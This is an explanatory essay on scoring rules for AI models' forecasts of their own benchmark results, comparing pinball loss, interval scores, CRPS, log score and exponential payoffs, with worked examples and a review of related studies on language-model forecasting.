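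Hit-or-miss scoring with a fixed window elicits the midpoint of the window of that width that contains the most probability. Shrinking the window brings this midpoint closer to the mode, but a narrow window contains few results, so estimates from data become unreliable. Dearborn and Frongillo describe a simulation in which Heinrich drew samples from a distribution with two peaks and tried to find the higher one using six window widths. At every width, the estimate was closer to the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials. An evaluator who wants something like a most likely score would do better to choose a window wide enough to matter in practice and tell the model its width.

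### Quantiles and unequal costs

The median is one of a family of quantities called quantiles. The quantile at level α is the value that the result has probability α of falling at or below, so the median is the quantile at 0.5. (When results come in jumps, as in the 10/60/70 belief, it is the point where the cumulative probability reaches α.) The pinball loss elicits any quantile. For a forecast x and a result y, the penalty is:

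- α(y − x) if the result is above the forecast
- (1 − α)(x − y) if the result is at or below the forecast

At α = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error. At other levels, it weights overestimates and underestimates differently. Raising the forecast slightly increases the loss by 1 − α per point if the result is lower than the forecast, and reduces it by α per point if the result is higher. If F is the probability of a lower result, the expected increase and reduction are equal when (1 − α)F = α(1 − F), which means F = α.

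This makes the pinball loss useful when overestimates and underestimates do different amounts of harm. Suppose an evaluator uses a self-forecast to decide how much security to prepare for a test of hacking skills, and each point of underestimation does four times as much harm as a point of overestimation. The right level is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the model with the 10/60/70 belief should forecast 70. If a company is instead using the forecast to promise a customer a certain performance, overestimates might do four times as much harm. The level is then 0.2, and the best forecast for a model with the same belief is 10.

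With quantile forecasts, the evaluator can also choose the scale on which to measure errors. Gneiting shows that the pinball formula still elicits the same quantile if the evaluator first applies any strictly increasing transformation to both the forecast and the result. An evaluator who thinks that going from 98% to 99% is a bigger achievement than going from 50% to 51% could measure errors in log-odds, where the first gap is about 18 times the second, and the best forecast would still be the median. This doesn't work for the mean, because the mean of a transformed score generally differs from the transformed mean. Among penalties that depend only on the size and direction of the error, squared error and its rescaled versions are the only ones that elicit the mean.

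### Intervals

An interval forecast states two quantiles, usually those at 0.1 and 0.9 for an 80% interval. Evaluators sometimes check only how often results fall inside the intervals, but a model can pass that check without knowing anything about the benchmarks. If it states 0 to 100 for four benchmarks in every five and an extremely narrow range for the fifth, its 80% intervals would contain the result 80% of the time.

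The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. Let l and u be the ends of the interval and let a be the probability left outside it, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval. The penalty is:

- u − l if the result is inside the interval
- u − l plus 2/a times the distance to the nearest end if the result is outside

For an 80% interval, each point by which the result falls outside therefore adds 10 to the penalty. A model that states an interval of 50 to 75 has a penalty of 25 if it scores 51, and 75 if it scores 45. An interval of 0 to 100 can't miss, but its penalty is always 100. The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses for the two ends, multiplied by 2/a, so a forecaster does best by stating its real quantiles. The model with the 10/60/70 belief should state 10 to 70, for a penalty of 60. If it ignored the possible breakdown and stated 60 to 70, its penalty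 would be 10 most of the time but 510 after a breakdown, for an expected penalty of 235. Penalties like this are the reason some evaluators set a floor on interval scores.

The weighted interval score extends this to a median m and any number K of intervals:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (a_k/2)·IS_k] / (K + ½)

Here IS_k is the interval score for interval k, and a_k is the probability outside it. The weights make the formula equal to twice the average pinball loss over all the quantiles the forecaster stated. With the 10/60/70 belief, the median is 60, a 40% interval runs from 10 to 60 and an 80% interval runs from 10 to 70. The weighted interval score is 8.4 if the result is 60, 14.4 if it is 70 and 18.4 if it is 10. This format suits language models, which can easily state five numbers but may struggle to write out a whole distribution.

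### Full distributions

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades a complete distribution. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and y is the result, then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the result. The second term rewards spread, and without it a forecaster would score best by putting all its probability on the median.

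For the 10/60/70 belief, the average distance between two draws is 28.5, so the second term is 14.25. If the result is 60, the first term is 0.45 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 25, and the CRPS is 10.75. If the result is 10, the first term is 0.30 × 50 + 0.25 × 60 = 30, and the CRPS is 15.75. A result of 70 also gives 15.75. Under this belief, the expected penalty is 14.25.

CRPS connects the scores for single numbers with the Brier score. For a point forecast, two draws from the forecast are always identical, so the second term is zero and CRPS equals absolute error. An evaluator can therefore use it to compare a model that states a distribution with one that states a single number. With the 10/60/70 belief, stating the whole belief instead of only the median lowers the expected penalty by 10.75, from 25 to 14.25.

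CRPS is also a sum of Brier scores. For any threshold z, the forecast distribution implies a probability that the result will be z or less. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives the formula for adding up the squared errors of these probabilities over every threshold. Suppose the result is 60. For each threshold between 10 and 60, the forecast gave a 45% chance to a result at or below it, which didn't happen, so these thresholds contribute 0.45² × 50 = 10.125. For each threshold between 60 and 70, it gave a 75% chance to a result at or below it, which did happen, so these contribute 0.25² × 10 = 0.625. The total is again 10.75. Someone who will use the forecast to decide whether the model clears a pass mark, but doesn't yet know the mark, has a good reason to choose CRPS.

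### Distance from the outcome

The log score depends only on the probability (or, for a continuous quantity, the probability density) given to the result, not on how far the rest of the probability was from it. Suppose two models each give a 30% chance to the actual score of 60. The first puts its remaining 70% on a score of 55, and the second puts it on 10. Both have a log penalty of 1.20, but the first has a CRPS penalty of 2.45 and the second has one of 24.5.

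Du argues that a scoring rule should ignore distance, as the log score does, and that CRPS can produce perverse results. CRPS is lowest when the result falls at the median of the forecast, however little probability the forecaster put there. If a model with the 10/60/70 belief scores 40, a result to which it gave zero probability, its CRPS is 12.75. That is better than the 15.75 it gets for a score of 10, the result to which it gave the highest probability.

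This comparison doesn't give the model any reason to misstate its belief, since it can't choose the result. But the same feature can affect comparisons between forecasters. Suppose the result is 40, and a second model had given a 20% probability to a result of 40 and an 80% probability to a result of 80. Its CRPS is 25.6, about twice as bad as the first model's, although the first model had ruled out what happened. The log score reverses the order, with a penalty of 1.61 for the second model and an infinite one for the first. The choice between the two rules depends on whether a forecast that is close to the result is useful. For most decisions about benchmark scores it probably is, because it would usually have led to the same decision as a correct forecast. If the evaluator mainly wants to know whether the run will break down, the probability given to that event matters more than how close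 the forecast was.

The log score and CRPS also treat overconfidence differently. Du compares a forecast that is too wide with one that is too narrow by the same factor. Suppose a model's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and two forecasters both get the centre right, but one states a standard deviation of 20 and the other states 5. The expected log penalty is 4.04 for the wide forecast and 4.53 for the narrow one, while the expected CRPS penalties are 6.56 and 6.10. The log score therefore favours the cautious forecaster and CRPS favours the overconfident one, although both scores are strictly proper. A forecast that states the true standard deviation of 10 beats both under either score, with a log penalty of 3.72 and a CRPS penalty of 5.64.

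Du recommends that evaluators always include the log score, but for benchmark results this requires care with probability densities. A model that expects a 45% chance of scoring exactly 10 could describe this as a spike one point wide, with a density of 0.45 and a log penalty of 0.80 if it does score 10. If it made the spike a hundredth of a point wide, the density would be 45 and the penalty −3.81. The belief is practically the same, but the log score is much better, and it improves without limit as the spike narrows. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing score ranges in advance and asking for the probability of each.

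## Payoffs that shrink exponentially with absolute error

The exponential payoff, the earlier example of a flattening score, grades single-number forecasts. For a forecast x, a result y and a tolerance c that the evaluator chooses, it pays

exp(−|x − y|/c).

Each additional c points of error multiplies the payoff by 0.37. The last column of the table shows how much one more point of error reduces the payoff when the tolerance is 10 points.

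| Error | Payoff | Cost of one more point, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.095 |
| c/2 | 0.61 | 0.058 |
| c | 0.37 | 0.035 |
| 2c | 0.14 | 0.013 |
| 3c | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 5c | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

The formula is meant for quantities such as benchmark scores. It fails for probabilities of success, for the same reason that absolute error does. If a model estimates that it has a 70% chance of completing a task and the tolerance is 0.5, its expected payoff is 0.46 if it reports 70% and 0.74 if it reports 100%.

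### What the payoff rewards

If the forecaster's belief has the density f, the expected payoff for stating x is

∫ f(y)·exp(−|x − y|/c) dy.

The curve exp(−|u|/c), divided by 2c so that its area is 1, is the density of the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls equally on both sides. The integral therefore blurs the belief by replacing each possible result with a Laplace curve centred on it, weighted by its probability, and adding the curves together. The best forecast is the value where the blurred belief is highest.

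The tolerance c sets the amount of blurring. When c is very small, the blurred belief is close to the original, so the best forecast is close to the mode. When c is much larger than any plausible error, exp(−|x − y|/c) is approximately 1 − |x − y|/c. Maximising the expected payoff is then the same as minimising the expected absolute error, so the best forecast is close to the median. For values of c in between, the forecaster balances the probability above the forecast against the probability below it, as for the median, but more distant results count for less.

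To show how much this matters, the table lists the expected payoffs of four forecasts under the 10/60/70 belief, which gives those scores probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%.

| Forecast | c = 5 | c = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the mode) | 0.450 | 0.636 |
| 40 (the mean) | 0.007 | 0.585 |
| 60 (the median) | 0.334 | 0.670 |
| 70 | 0.291 | 0.631 |

An honest model should forecast 10 at the small tolerance and 60 at the large one, even though its belief is the same. A forecast of 60 earns full credit if the result is 60 and partial credit if it is 70, so it has a higher expected payoff than a forecast of 10 once 0.30 + 0.25·exp(−10/c) exceeds 0.45, which happens at a tolerance of about 19.6 points. An evaluator who doesn't tell the model the tolerance can't expect it to know which number to state, and can't tell afterwards whether a forecast of 10 was the model's most likely result or its median.

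Forecasting the mean does badly at both tolerances. When a belief consists of a few separate results, the expected payoff is convex between neighboring ones, so the best forecast is one of the possible results.

A narrow tolerance also favours outcomes with predictable scores over likelier outcomes with uncertain ones. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance to a breakdown that would leave it with a score of exactly 10, and otherwise expects a score normally distributed around 60 with a standard deviation of 12. With a tolerance of 5, forecasting 10 has an expected payoff of 0.30 and forecasting 60 has one of 0.20, because even a successful run usually scores too far from 60 for a high payoff. The model therefore does best by forecasting a breakdown it considers unlikely. With a tolerance of 10, the expected payoffs are 0.31 and 0.33, and the model should forecast 60.

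The tolerance should therefore be at least comparable to the variation between runs. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, luck alone reduces the expected payoff of a forecaster who knows the exact centre to 0.29 with a tolerance of 5, 0.52 with a tolerance of 12 and 0.70 with a tolerance of 24.

### Reasons to use one

A payoff between 0 and 1 is convenient because the evaluator can average it over benchmarks with different scales, use it as a reward that is never negative, and explain it in a sentence.

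An exponential payoff also limits the effect of a single broken run. Suppose a model's forecasts miss by 3 points on 19 runs and by 60 on a twentieth, because the machine crashed. The crash nearly doubles the mean absolute error, from 3 to 5.9, and raises the mean squared error from 9 to 189. With a tolerance of 10, the average exponential payoff falls only from 0.74 to 0.70. This small drop is preferable if crashes have nothing to do with the model's ability, but if the evaluator wanted the model to foresee them, the payoff mostly hides its failure to do so.

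*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) gives similar reasons for bounding scores, based on building an app that trains people to state well-calibrated probabilities. Users lose motivation if they can't recover from one terrible prediction. And if one or two huge misses dominate each person's average, the evaluator needs many more predictions to tell who is more skilled. Greenberg is willing to give up propriety when it conflicts with properties that matter more for training. But he doubts that all maximal errors are equally bad. Someone who is 90% confident that a number lies in a tiny range just above one billion, when the answer is 10, seems more wrong than someone who is certain of the wrong answer to a true/false question. The exponential payoff does not reflect such differences.

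The shape of an exponential payoff matches how people judge predictions. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies in which laypeople made or evaluated single-number predictions. Participants reacted less to each additional unit of error and preferred predictive models built with the same diminishing sensitivity. When making predictions, they tended to choose the mode of a distribution and kept to values that could occur. An exponential payoff with a small tolerance rewards both habits.

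Dietvorst suggests several explanations. People may remember predictions only as right, almost right or wrong. They may care about outperforming others, which any large error would prevent, or they may have absorbed the standards of contests that reward only the winner. None of these explanations implies that the size of a large error doesn't matter to someone who has to act on the forecast. The studies are better evidence about how to interpret human predictions than about how to score an AI system's. For example, researchers who treat a person's prediction as a mean will misjudge that person's beliefs if it was a mode.

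### Scoring a stated distribution

When a model forecasts a whole distribution, an obvious extension is to average the payoff over it. A model that assigns 45% to 10, 30% to 60 and 25% to 70 would receive 45% of the payoff for forecasting 10, plus 30% of the payoff for 60 and 25% of the payoff for 70.

This average is improper. The expected score of a stated distribution is a weighted average of the expected scores of its separate numbers, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The forecaster does best by putting all the probability on the number with the highest expected score. With a tolerance of 5, a model with the 10/60/70 belief has an expected score of 0.375 if it reports that belief and 0.450 if it reports certainty in 10. The linear rule for probabilities of success has the same flaw.

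The repair is to subtract a charge for concentration. Write k(x, y) for the exponential payoff, and let X and X′ be two independent draws from the stated distribution. The repaired score is

E k(X, y) − ½E k(X, X′).

If a forecast puts all its probability on one value, the two draws are always identical, so the penalty is ½. A more spread-out forecast has a smaller penalty because its draws fall close together less often. The table gives expected scores under the 10/60/70 belief.

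| Statement | Average payoff, c = 5 | Repaired, c = 5 | Average payoff, c = 50 | Repaired, c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 10 | 0.450 | −0.050 | 0.636 | 0.136 |
| Certain of 60 | 0.334 | −0.166 | 0.670 | 0.170 |
| The honest distribution | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.645 | 0.322 |

Honest reporting now scores better at both tolerances. The repaired score always lies between −½ and ½, so an evaluator who wants to avoid negative payments can add ½ to every score without changing incentives. A point forecast gets its ordinary exponential payoff minus ½, so the evaluator can grade point forecasts and distributions on the same scale, as with CRPS.

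To see why honesty is always best, let d be the difference between the stated and the believed probability of each possible result. The expected score of a dishonest statement falls short of the honest one by

½ Σ d(x)·d(x′)·k(x, x′),

summed over all pairs of results. Claiming certainty in 10 gives differences of 0.55, −0.30 and −0.25, and with a tolerance of 5 the formula gives a shortfall of 0.238, which is the gap between 0.188 and −0.050. A function k for which this sum can never be negative is called positive definite. The exponential payoff has this property, because it is a mixture of cosine waves in which every frequency has a positive weight. Since no frequency is missing, the sum is zero only if every difference is zero, so the repaired score is strictly proper.

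Scores built this way are called kernel scores because the function k, which measures how close two results are, is called a kernel. *Generalized Engression Models* (Shen, Guo and Bach, 2026) uses such scores to train statistical models, and writes them as penalties based on distance instead of closeness. If the distance is |x − y|, the result is CRPS. If it is 1 for any two different results and 0 otherwise, the result is half the Brier score for several categories. When a forecaster reports a distribution other than the one they believe, their expected penalty rises by half the squared "maximum mean discrepancy", a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

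The repaired exponential score lies between these two cases. As the tolerance c approaches zero, 1 − exp(−|x − y|/c) approaches 1 for any two different results, and the penalty becomes half the Brier score, which gives no credit for near misses. As c grows, the penalty multiplied by c approaches CRPS, which reduces credit in proportion to distance. For point forecasts, increasing c from near zero moves the best answer from the mode to the median. For distributions, the honest forecast is best at every tolerance, and c only determines which errors are penalized more.

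### Capping the distance and capping the score

*Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) calls a score robust if, for each fixed forecast, it stays within limits however extreme the result. This is weaker than being bounded, since the limits may differ from one forecast to another. When the forecast is a bell curve, the log penalty grows with the square of the distance to the result and CRPS grows in proportion to the distance, so neither is robust. CRPS can't exceed 100 for benchmark scores between 0 and 100, so robustness matters more for quantities with no upper limit, such as running time.

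Their example has two models that each forecast two quantities with bell curves. The results are 0 and 0.5.

| | First quantity: centre, standard deviation | Second quantity: centre, standard deviation | Average CRPS penalty | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0, 0.01 | 5, 0.8 | 2.02 | 6.42 |
| Model 2 | 0, 0.1 | 4.9, 0.85 | 1.97 | 6.38 |

Both models centre their forecasts on the true value of the first quantity, but Model 1's forecast is ten times as precise. Both are badly wrong on the second quantity, where Model 2 is slightly closer and slightly less confident. CRPS and the log score rank Model 2 higher, because the small difference between two large misses outweighs the large difference in precision on the first quantity. The repaired exponential score with a tolerance of 1 ranks Model 1 higher, giving it an average payoff of 0.134 against 0.129 for Model 2.

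Bolin and Wallin propose a robust version of CRPS that replaces the distance |x − y| with c whenever it exceeds c. Unlike the capped log score, this score is proper, because the cap applies to the distances inside the formula. It limits both the comparison with the result and the comparison between two draws from the forecast, which keeps the two terms in balance. They prove that the amount by which the distance falls short of c is a positive definite kernel, a triangle that falls from its peak to zero at a distance of c. The exponential kernel has a similar shape, but its tail never reaches zero.

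Bolin and Wallin acknowledge that a fixed tolerance, such as the one in their own score, protects against misses that are large in absolute terms but not against misses that are large only relative to the forecaster's stated uncertainty. If a model forecasts 60 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the result is 65, it has missed by ten standard deviations, yet with a tolerance of 20 this counts as a small error. A fixed tolerance also gives less weight to benchmarks on which scores vary widely. As far as Bolin and Wallin know, nobody has found a proper rule that protects against outliers relative to the true spread of results. They suggest setting the tolerance from a reference forecast, which they consider workable in practice but still problematic.

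### Transformations that break a proper score

The exponential payoff is a transformation of absolute error, and both rank any two forecasts of a single result in the same order. But they can elicit different forecasts when the forecaster is uncertain, because averaging the payoff over the possible results isn't the same as averaging the absolute error and then transforming it.

Taking an exponential can also make a proper score improper. Someone who prefers payoffs between 0 and 1 might take the exponential of minus the log penalty. The payoff is then the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, which is the improper linear rule.

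An exponential payoff based on CRPS is no safer. Suppose an evaluator gives each forecast a payoff of exp(−CRPS/5). A model that honestly reports the 10/60/70 belief has an expected payoff of 0.065, because its CRPS is never below 10.75. If it claims to be certain of 10, its CRPS equals the absolute error and its expected payoff rises to 0.450. The false claim gives it a chance at a CRPS of zero, which the exponential rewards heavily enough to outweigh the risk of a large error.

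Dividing a score by a quantity that depends on the forecast usually isn't safe either, but Bolin and Wallin prove that one such transformation works. Let L be a penalty from a proper rule that is always positive, and let M be the penalty that the forecaster would expect if the stated distribution were true. The transformed penalty

L/M + ln M

is also proper. Dividing by M puts stable and volatile benchmarks on a similar footing, while the term ln M removes the incentive to exaggerate uncertainty in order to shrink the ratio. Applied to CRPS, this gives what Bolin and Wallin call the scaled CRPS, apart from constants. It isn't robust, since L can still grow without limit, but it also prefers Model 1 in their example.

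### Related scores in practice

No published evaluation of AI self-forecasts appears to have used the exponential payoff. In the closest example, *Time-R1*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to work out when a news event happened from a headline and summary, and later to predict the dates of events after the model's training data ended. The accuracy part of the reward is the exponential payoff, with the error in months. The reward also includes small bonuses for correct formatting and penalties for long or repetitive answers, so the total ranges from −0.8 to 1.1.

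Liu and colleagues varied the tolerance during the first stage of training. For events that the original model could already date to within 3 months, the tolerance was 10 months. For harder events, it started at about 14 months and shrank gradually to 10. The resulting model consistently scored higher than one trained with a fixed, strict reward. A likely reason is that the payoff rises very little when a guess that is far off improves, so the model has little to learn from. Improving a guess from 40 months off to 30 raises the payoff by 0.03 with a tolerance of 10 months, and by 0.06 with a tolerance of 14. All the tests used a tolerance of 10 months, so the change in training did not affect how the models were compared.

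Another part of the reward shows why the tolerance shouldn't depend on the forecast. When the model estimates the time between two events, the published formula uses a tolerance of 20 months if the estimate is 25 months or more, and 10 to 14 months otherwise. Suppose the true gap is 20 months. With a tolerance of 10 months, an estimate of 24 scores 0.67 for this component. An estimate of 25 is further from the truth but scores 0.78, because its tolerance is 20 months.

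A second relative is the error measure in FOReCAst, a benchmark of 2,256 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Some of the questions ask for a date, such as when OpenAI would announce GPT-5. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, convert an error of e days into the penalty

2/(1 + exp(−αe)) − 1,

where α controls how quickly the penalty rises. They want to prevent extreme errors from dominating the average, and the version of May 2025 keeps the formula. The penalty is 0 for a perfect forecast and approaches 1 for a distant one. If 1/α plays the part of the tolerance, the penalty is 0.46 at an error of one tolerance, 0.91 at three and 0.99 at five. One minus this penalty behaves much like an exponential payoff, with a sharp peak and an exponential tail.

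Most of the models Yuan and colleagues tested had average penalties between 0.97 and 1.00 on the date questions. A model that always missed by the same amount would need an error of more than four times 1/α to score 0.97, so nearly all the errors were on the flat part of the curve and the models' scores barely differ. Many of the models were old and small, including GPT-2 from 2019, and none with reported date scores was tested on more than 26 date questions. Scores might have varied more among better forecasters, but a larger tolerance would have shown differences among these models.

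In the same benchmark, the penalty depends heavily on the units of the error. On questions that ask for a quantity, Yuan and colleagues apply their formula both to the error as a proportion of the true value and to the raw error. On the same 81 questions, the larger version of GPT-2 had an average penalty of 0.03 for proportional error and 0.75 for raw error. The formula gives small numbers small penalties, and errors are usually much smaller as proportions than as counts. An evaluator therefore has to choose the tolerance again whenever the units change.

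*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) uses a score from 0 to 1. A forecast in the wrong direction earns zero, while one in the right direction earns twice the smaller of the forecast and actual price moves, divided by their sum. Predicting +3% when the price rises by 5% therefore earns 0.75. This payoff equals one minus the FOReCAst penalty, with α set to 1 and the error measured as the difference between the logarithms of the two moves. If the price rises, forecasts of −1% and −50% both earn zero. A forecast of no change always earns zero, so a forecaster who expects no movement has to predict a rise or a fall to earn anything.

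Studies of models forecasting their own results have used other measures. Cole and colleagues compared the agents' forecasts with their actual scores in points, and *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports the mean error of predicted accuracy, also in points. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), which has agents design computer hardware and predict its performance, reports the median relative error and how often the agents' stated ranges contained the simulated result. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudever trained models to predict their own accuracy by minimising squared error, and judged the predictions mainly by correlation.

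*AgentTime* (2026) asked agents how many minutes a task would take them and compared each forecast with the actual running time as a ratio. An exponential payoff can also measure error as a ratio if the evaluator first takes logarithms of both times. With a tolerance of 1, the payoff is the shorter time divided by the longer. An agent that takes 10 minutes gets a payoff of one third whether it forecast 30 minutes or 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

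The average errors in these studies are not enough to calculate average exponential payoffs. With a tolerance of 10 points, a model that misses every benchmark by 22 points has an average payoff of 0.11. A model that is exactly right on half the benchmarks and misses the other half by 44 points has the same mean error, but its average payoff is 0.51. Regrading a study this way would require the individual forecasts and results.

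## How indifference to large misses changes who looks best

Two forecasters predict a model's percentage scores on the same ten benchmarks. Forecaster A misses by 2 points on eight of them and by 50 points on the other two. Forecaster B misses by 8 points on all ten.

| | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 11.6 | 8 | B |
| Root mean squared error | 22.4 | 8 | B |
| Median absolute error | 2 | 8 | A |
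| Average exponential payoff, c = 10 | 0.656 | 0.449 | A |
| Average exponential payoff, c = 50 | 0.842 | 0.852 | B |

With a tolerance of 10 points, A scores 0.82 on each of its eight good forecasts and less than 0.01 on each of the other two, while B scores 0.449 on every forecast. A therefore has the higher average at this tolerance, but B's is higher when the tolerance is above about 39.7 points.

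If A's two large misses grew from 50 points to 90, its mean absolute error would rise from 11.6 to 19.6, but its average payoff at a tolerance of 10 would fall by only about 0.001. A would have a higher average payoff than B (0.453 to 0.449) even if it missed by 50 points on 45 of every 100 questions.

The ranking reverses even between two strictly proper rules. B ranks first under CRPS, which equals absolute error here, and A ranks first under the repaired exponential score.

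Which forecaster is better depends on how the forecasts are used. Suppose an evaluator wants to skip benchmarks with predictable results, and a forecast is good enough only if it is within 5 points of the actual score. A's forecasts meet that standard eight times in ten, and B's never do. If the evaluator instead reserves staff time in proportion to the forecast score, and each point of error wastes the same amount of time, B's forecasts waste less time.

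### When scoring rules agree

Any penalty that grows with the size of the error is a sum of small increases. The increase at 20 points, for example, applies to every forecast that misses by more than 20. The ranking of forecasters therefore depends on how often each one's errors exceed each size and how much the penalty increases at that size.

| Size of error | A's errors above this size | B's errors above this size |
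|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 100% | 100% |
| 2 to 8 points | 20% | 100% |
| 8 to 50 points | 20% | 0% |

Suppose A misses by 2 points in 80% of its forecasts and by 50 in the other 20%, while B always misses by 8. Absolute error penalizes each extra point equally. A gains 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points on B from its small misses and loses 0.2 × 42 = 8.4 from its large ones, so B finishes 3.6 points ahead. The exponential payoff with a tolerance of 10 falls by 0.37 as the error grows from 2 to 8 points, and by only 0.44 as it grows from 8 to 50. Under this rule, A gains 0.30 from its small misses and loses 0.09 from its large ones, so A finishes 0.21 ahead.

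If one forecaster had a smaller share of errors above every size than the other, that forecaster would rank first under every penalty that grows with the error. Here, A has the smaller share above some sizes and B above others, so A ranks first under some penalties and B under others.

A similar test works for stated probabilities of success. Every proper scoring rule for yes/no outcomes adds up penalties across decision thresholds, so a forecaster with a lower average penalty at every threshold scores better under every such rule. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) calls this dominance and defines it for forecasts of a mean, which include probabilities because a probability is the mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1. An evaluator can check for dominance by plotting each forecaster's average penalty against the threshold in a Murphy diagram. With real data, the evaluator only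 needs to compare the penalties at the probabilities the forecasters stated. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* applies the test to ten forecasters who gave probabilities for 21 events, and finds dominance in some pairs but not in others.

Proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, but *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) describes a case in which they must agree. If two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one wins under every rule that strictly elicits the quantity being forecast. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) found that the choice of rule also matters in training. With limited data, models trained on different strictly proper rules performed differently, and training on a rule didn't necessarily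 give the best results under that rule.

Scoring rules agree often enough in practice that a reversal deserves investigation. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) cites a comparison in which three proper rules gave similar rankings to UK inflation forecasts from the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee and from outside forecasters. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes an experiment with five artificial forecasters. CRPS and the log score both ranked them correctly, with the best-informed forecaster first, but an improper linear score gave first place to one named PessimisticPenny.

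### Stronger language models and larger overshoots

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports that more capable language models look better or worse at forecasting depending on the scoring rule. Its main experiment uses a benchmark described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026). Computer players compete in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. A language model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts the game's state at seven points from turn 90 to turn 270.

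The questions come in matched binary and continuous forms. In the binary form, the model might give the probability that a civilisation's treasury will exceed some amount. In the continuous form, it gives five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for how much the treasury will hold. The researchers scored the binary answers with the Brier score and the continuous ones with CRPS.

They then compared each model's average score with its place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlations, where a positive value means that more capable models forecast better. There were 27 models for the binary questions and 28 for the others, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6.

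| Forecasts | Score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Binary questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Continuous questions, turn 90 | CRPS | +0.67 |
| Continuous questions, turn 270 | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Continuous questions about quantities that often fall, all turns | CRPS | −0.51 |
| The same forecasts, reduced to one threshold | Brier | +0.50 |

The last two rows score the same outputs. For each quantity and turn, Merrill and colleagues used the median of the actual results as a threshold, derived the probability of exceeding it from a model's quantiles, and calculated a Brier score. More capable models did better on that score and worse on CRPS, so differences in question wording can't explain the reversal.

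The upper quantiles explain this. When a quantity has been growing quickly, more capable models raise their 90% quantile because they extend the trend further, while their 10% quantile changes little. If the growth then stops, the 90% quantile ends up far above the result. At turn 90, more capable models had much better 90% quantiles by pinball loss (a correlation of +0.78 between capability and performance), but by turn 270 they had worse ones (−0.57).

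The Brier score at a single threshold depends on how much probability a forecast put on the wrong side of the threshold, while CRPS also depends on how far that probability was from the outcome. Suppose a treasury ends the game with 400 gold, and a model gave 75% to exactly 400 and 25% to 2,000. At a threshold of 500, its Brier score is 0.25² = 0.0625, and its CRPS is 0.0625 × 1,600 = 100. If it had put the 25% on 20,000 instead, the Brier score would be the same, but CRPS would rise to 1,225.

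To find out what triggers the pattern, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought a sudden drop. The correlation between capability and CRPS performance was −0.62 on these series and +0.61 on series that grew linearly before a similar drop. A sudden drop therefore did not produce the reversal unless growth had been accelerating before it.

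The reversal also appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers had chosen episodes in which they knew the trend had broken. Selecting episodes that way penalises anyone who took continued growth seriously, even if growth usually continues. A better test used data on measles in the United States before the vaccine, covering 1,339 combinations of state and season that the researchers did not select for severity. The correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead.

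### Whether more capable models really forecast worse

The paper's subtitle is *More Capable Language Models Make Worse Forecasts When It Matters Most*. The evidence supports this for users whose losses grow in proportion to the error, but several of the paper's results narrow the claim.

More capable models were better calibrated at the upper end. For measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead, the models' 90% quantiles were above the result only 21% of the time on average, and capability correlated at +0.54 with coming closer to the correct 90%. Merrill and colleagues attribute the more capable models' poor CRPS to high quantiles in the "more common" cases where the result stayed low. In the measles data, however, the result usually exceeded the average model's 90% quantile, so a minority of enormous overshoots must account for much of the penalty. This makes the stronger models resemble forecaster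 A.

At 20 weeks, five models overshot so far that their average CRPS exceeded 100,000 cases. The study's three Mistral models averaged about 400 at 16 weeks. They forecast well despite middling capability, and removing them weakened the 16-week correlation from −0.40 to −0.20, which is no longer statistically significant.

Merrill and colleagues compared base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models with versions trained further to follow instructions. Their results show how much the treatment of extreme errors can matter and where it stops mattering. The table gives CRPS for forecasts of the artificial epidemics 210 days ahead.

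| Model | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, base | 26,000 | 3,100 | 190 |
| 70 billion parameters, instruction-trained | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.1 million | 230 |
| 405 billion parameters, base | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 67,000 | 680 |
| 405 billion parameters, instruction-trained | 3.9 × 10⁵⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 23,000 |

The researchers recommend unbounded scores, but they called the largest means physically meaningless and had to use trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme results, to describe a typical case. For the smaller model, the instruction-trained version is only slightly worse at the median, so its poor average comes from a minority of series. For the larger model, even the median is 34 times as high, so the instruction-trained version would still look much worse if rare large misses were ignored.

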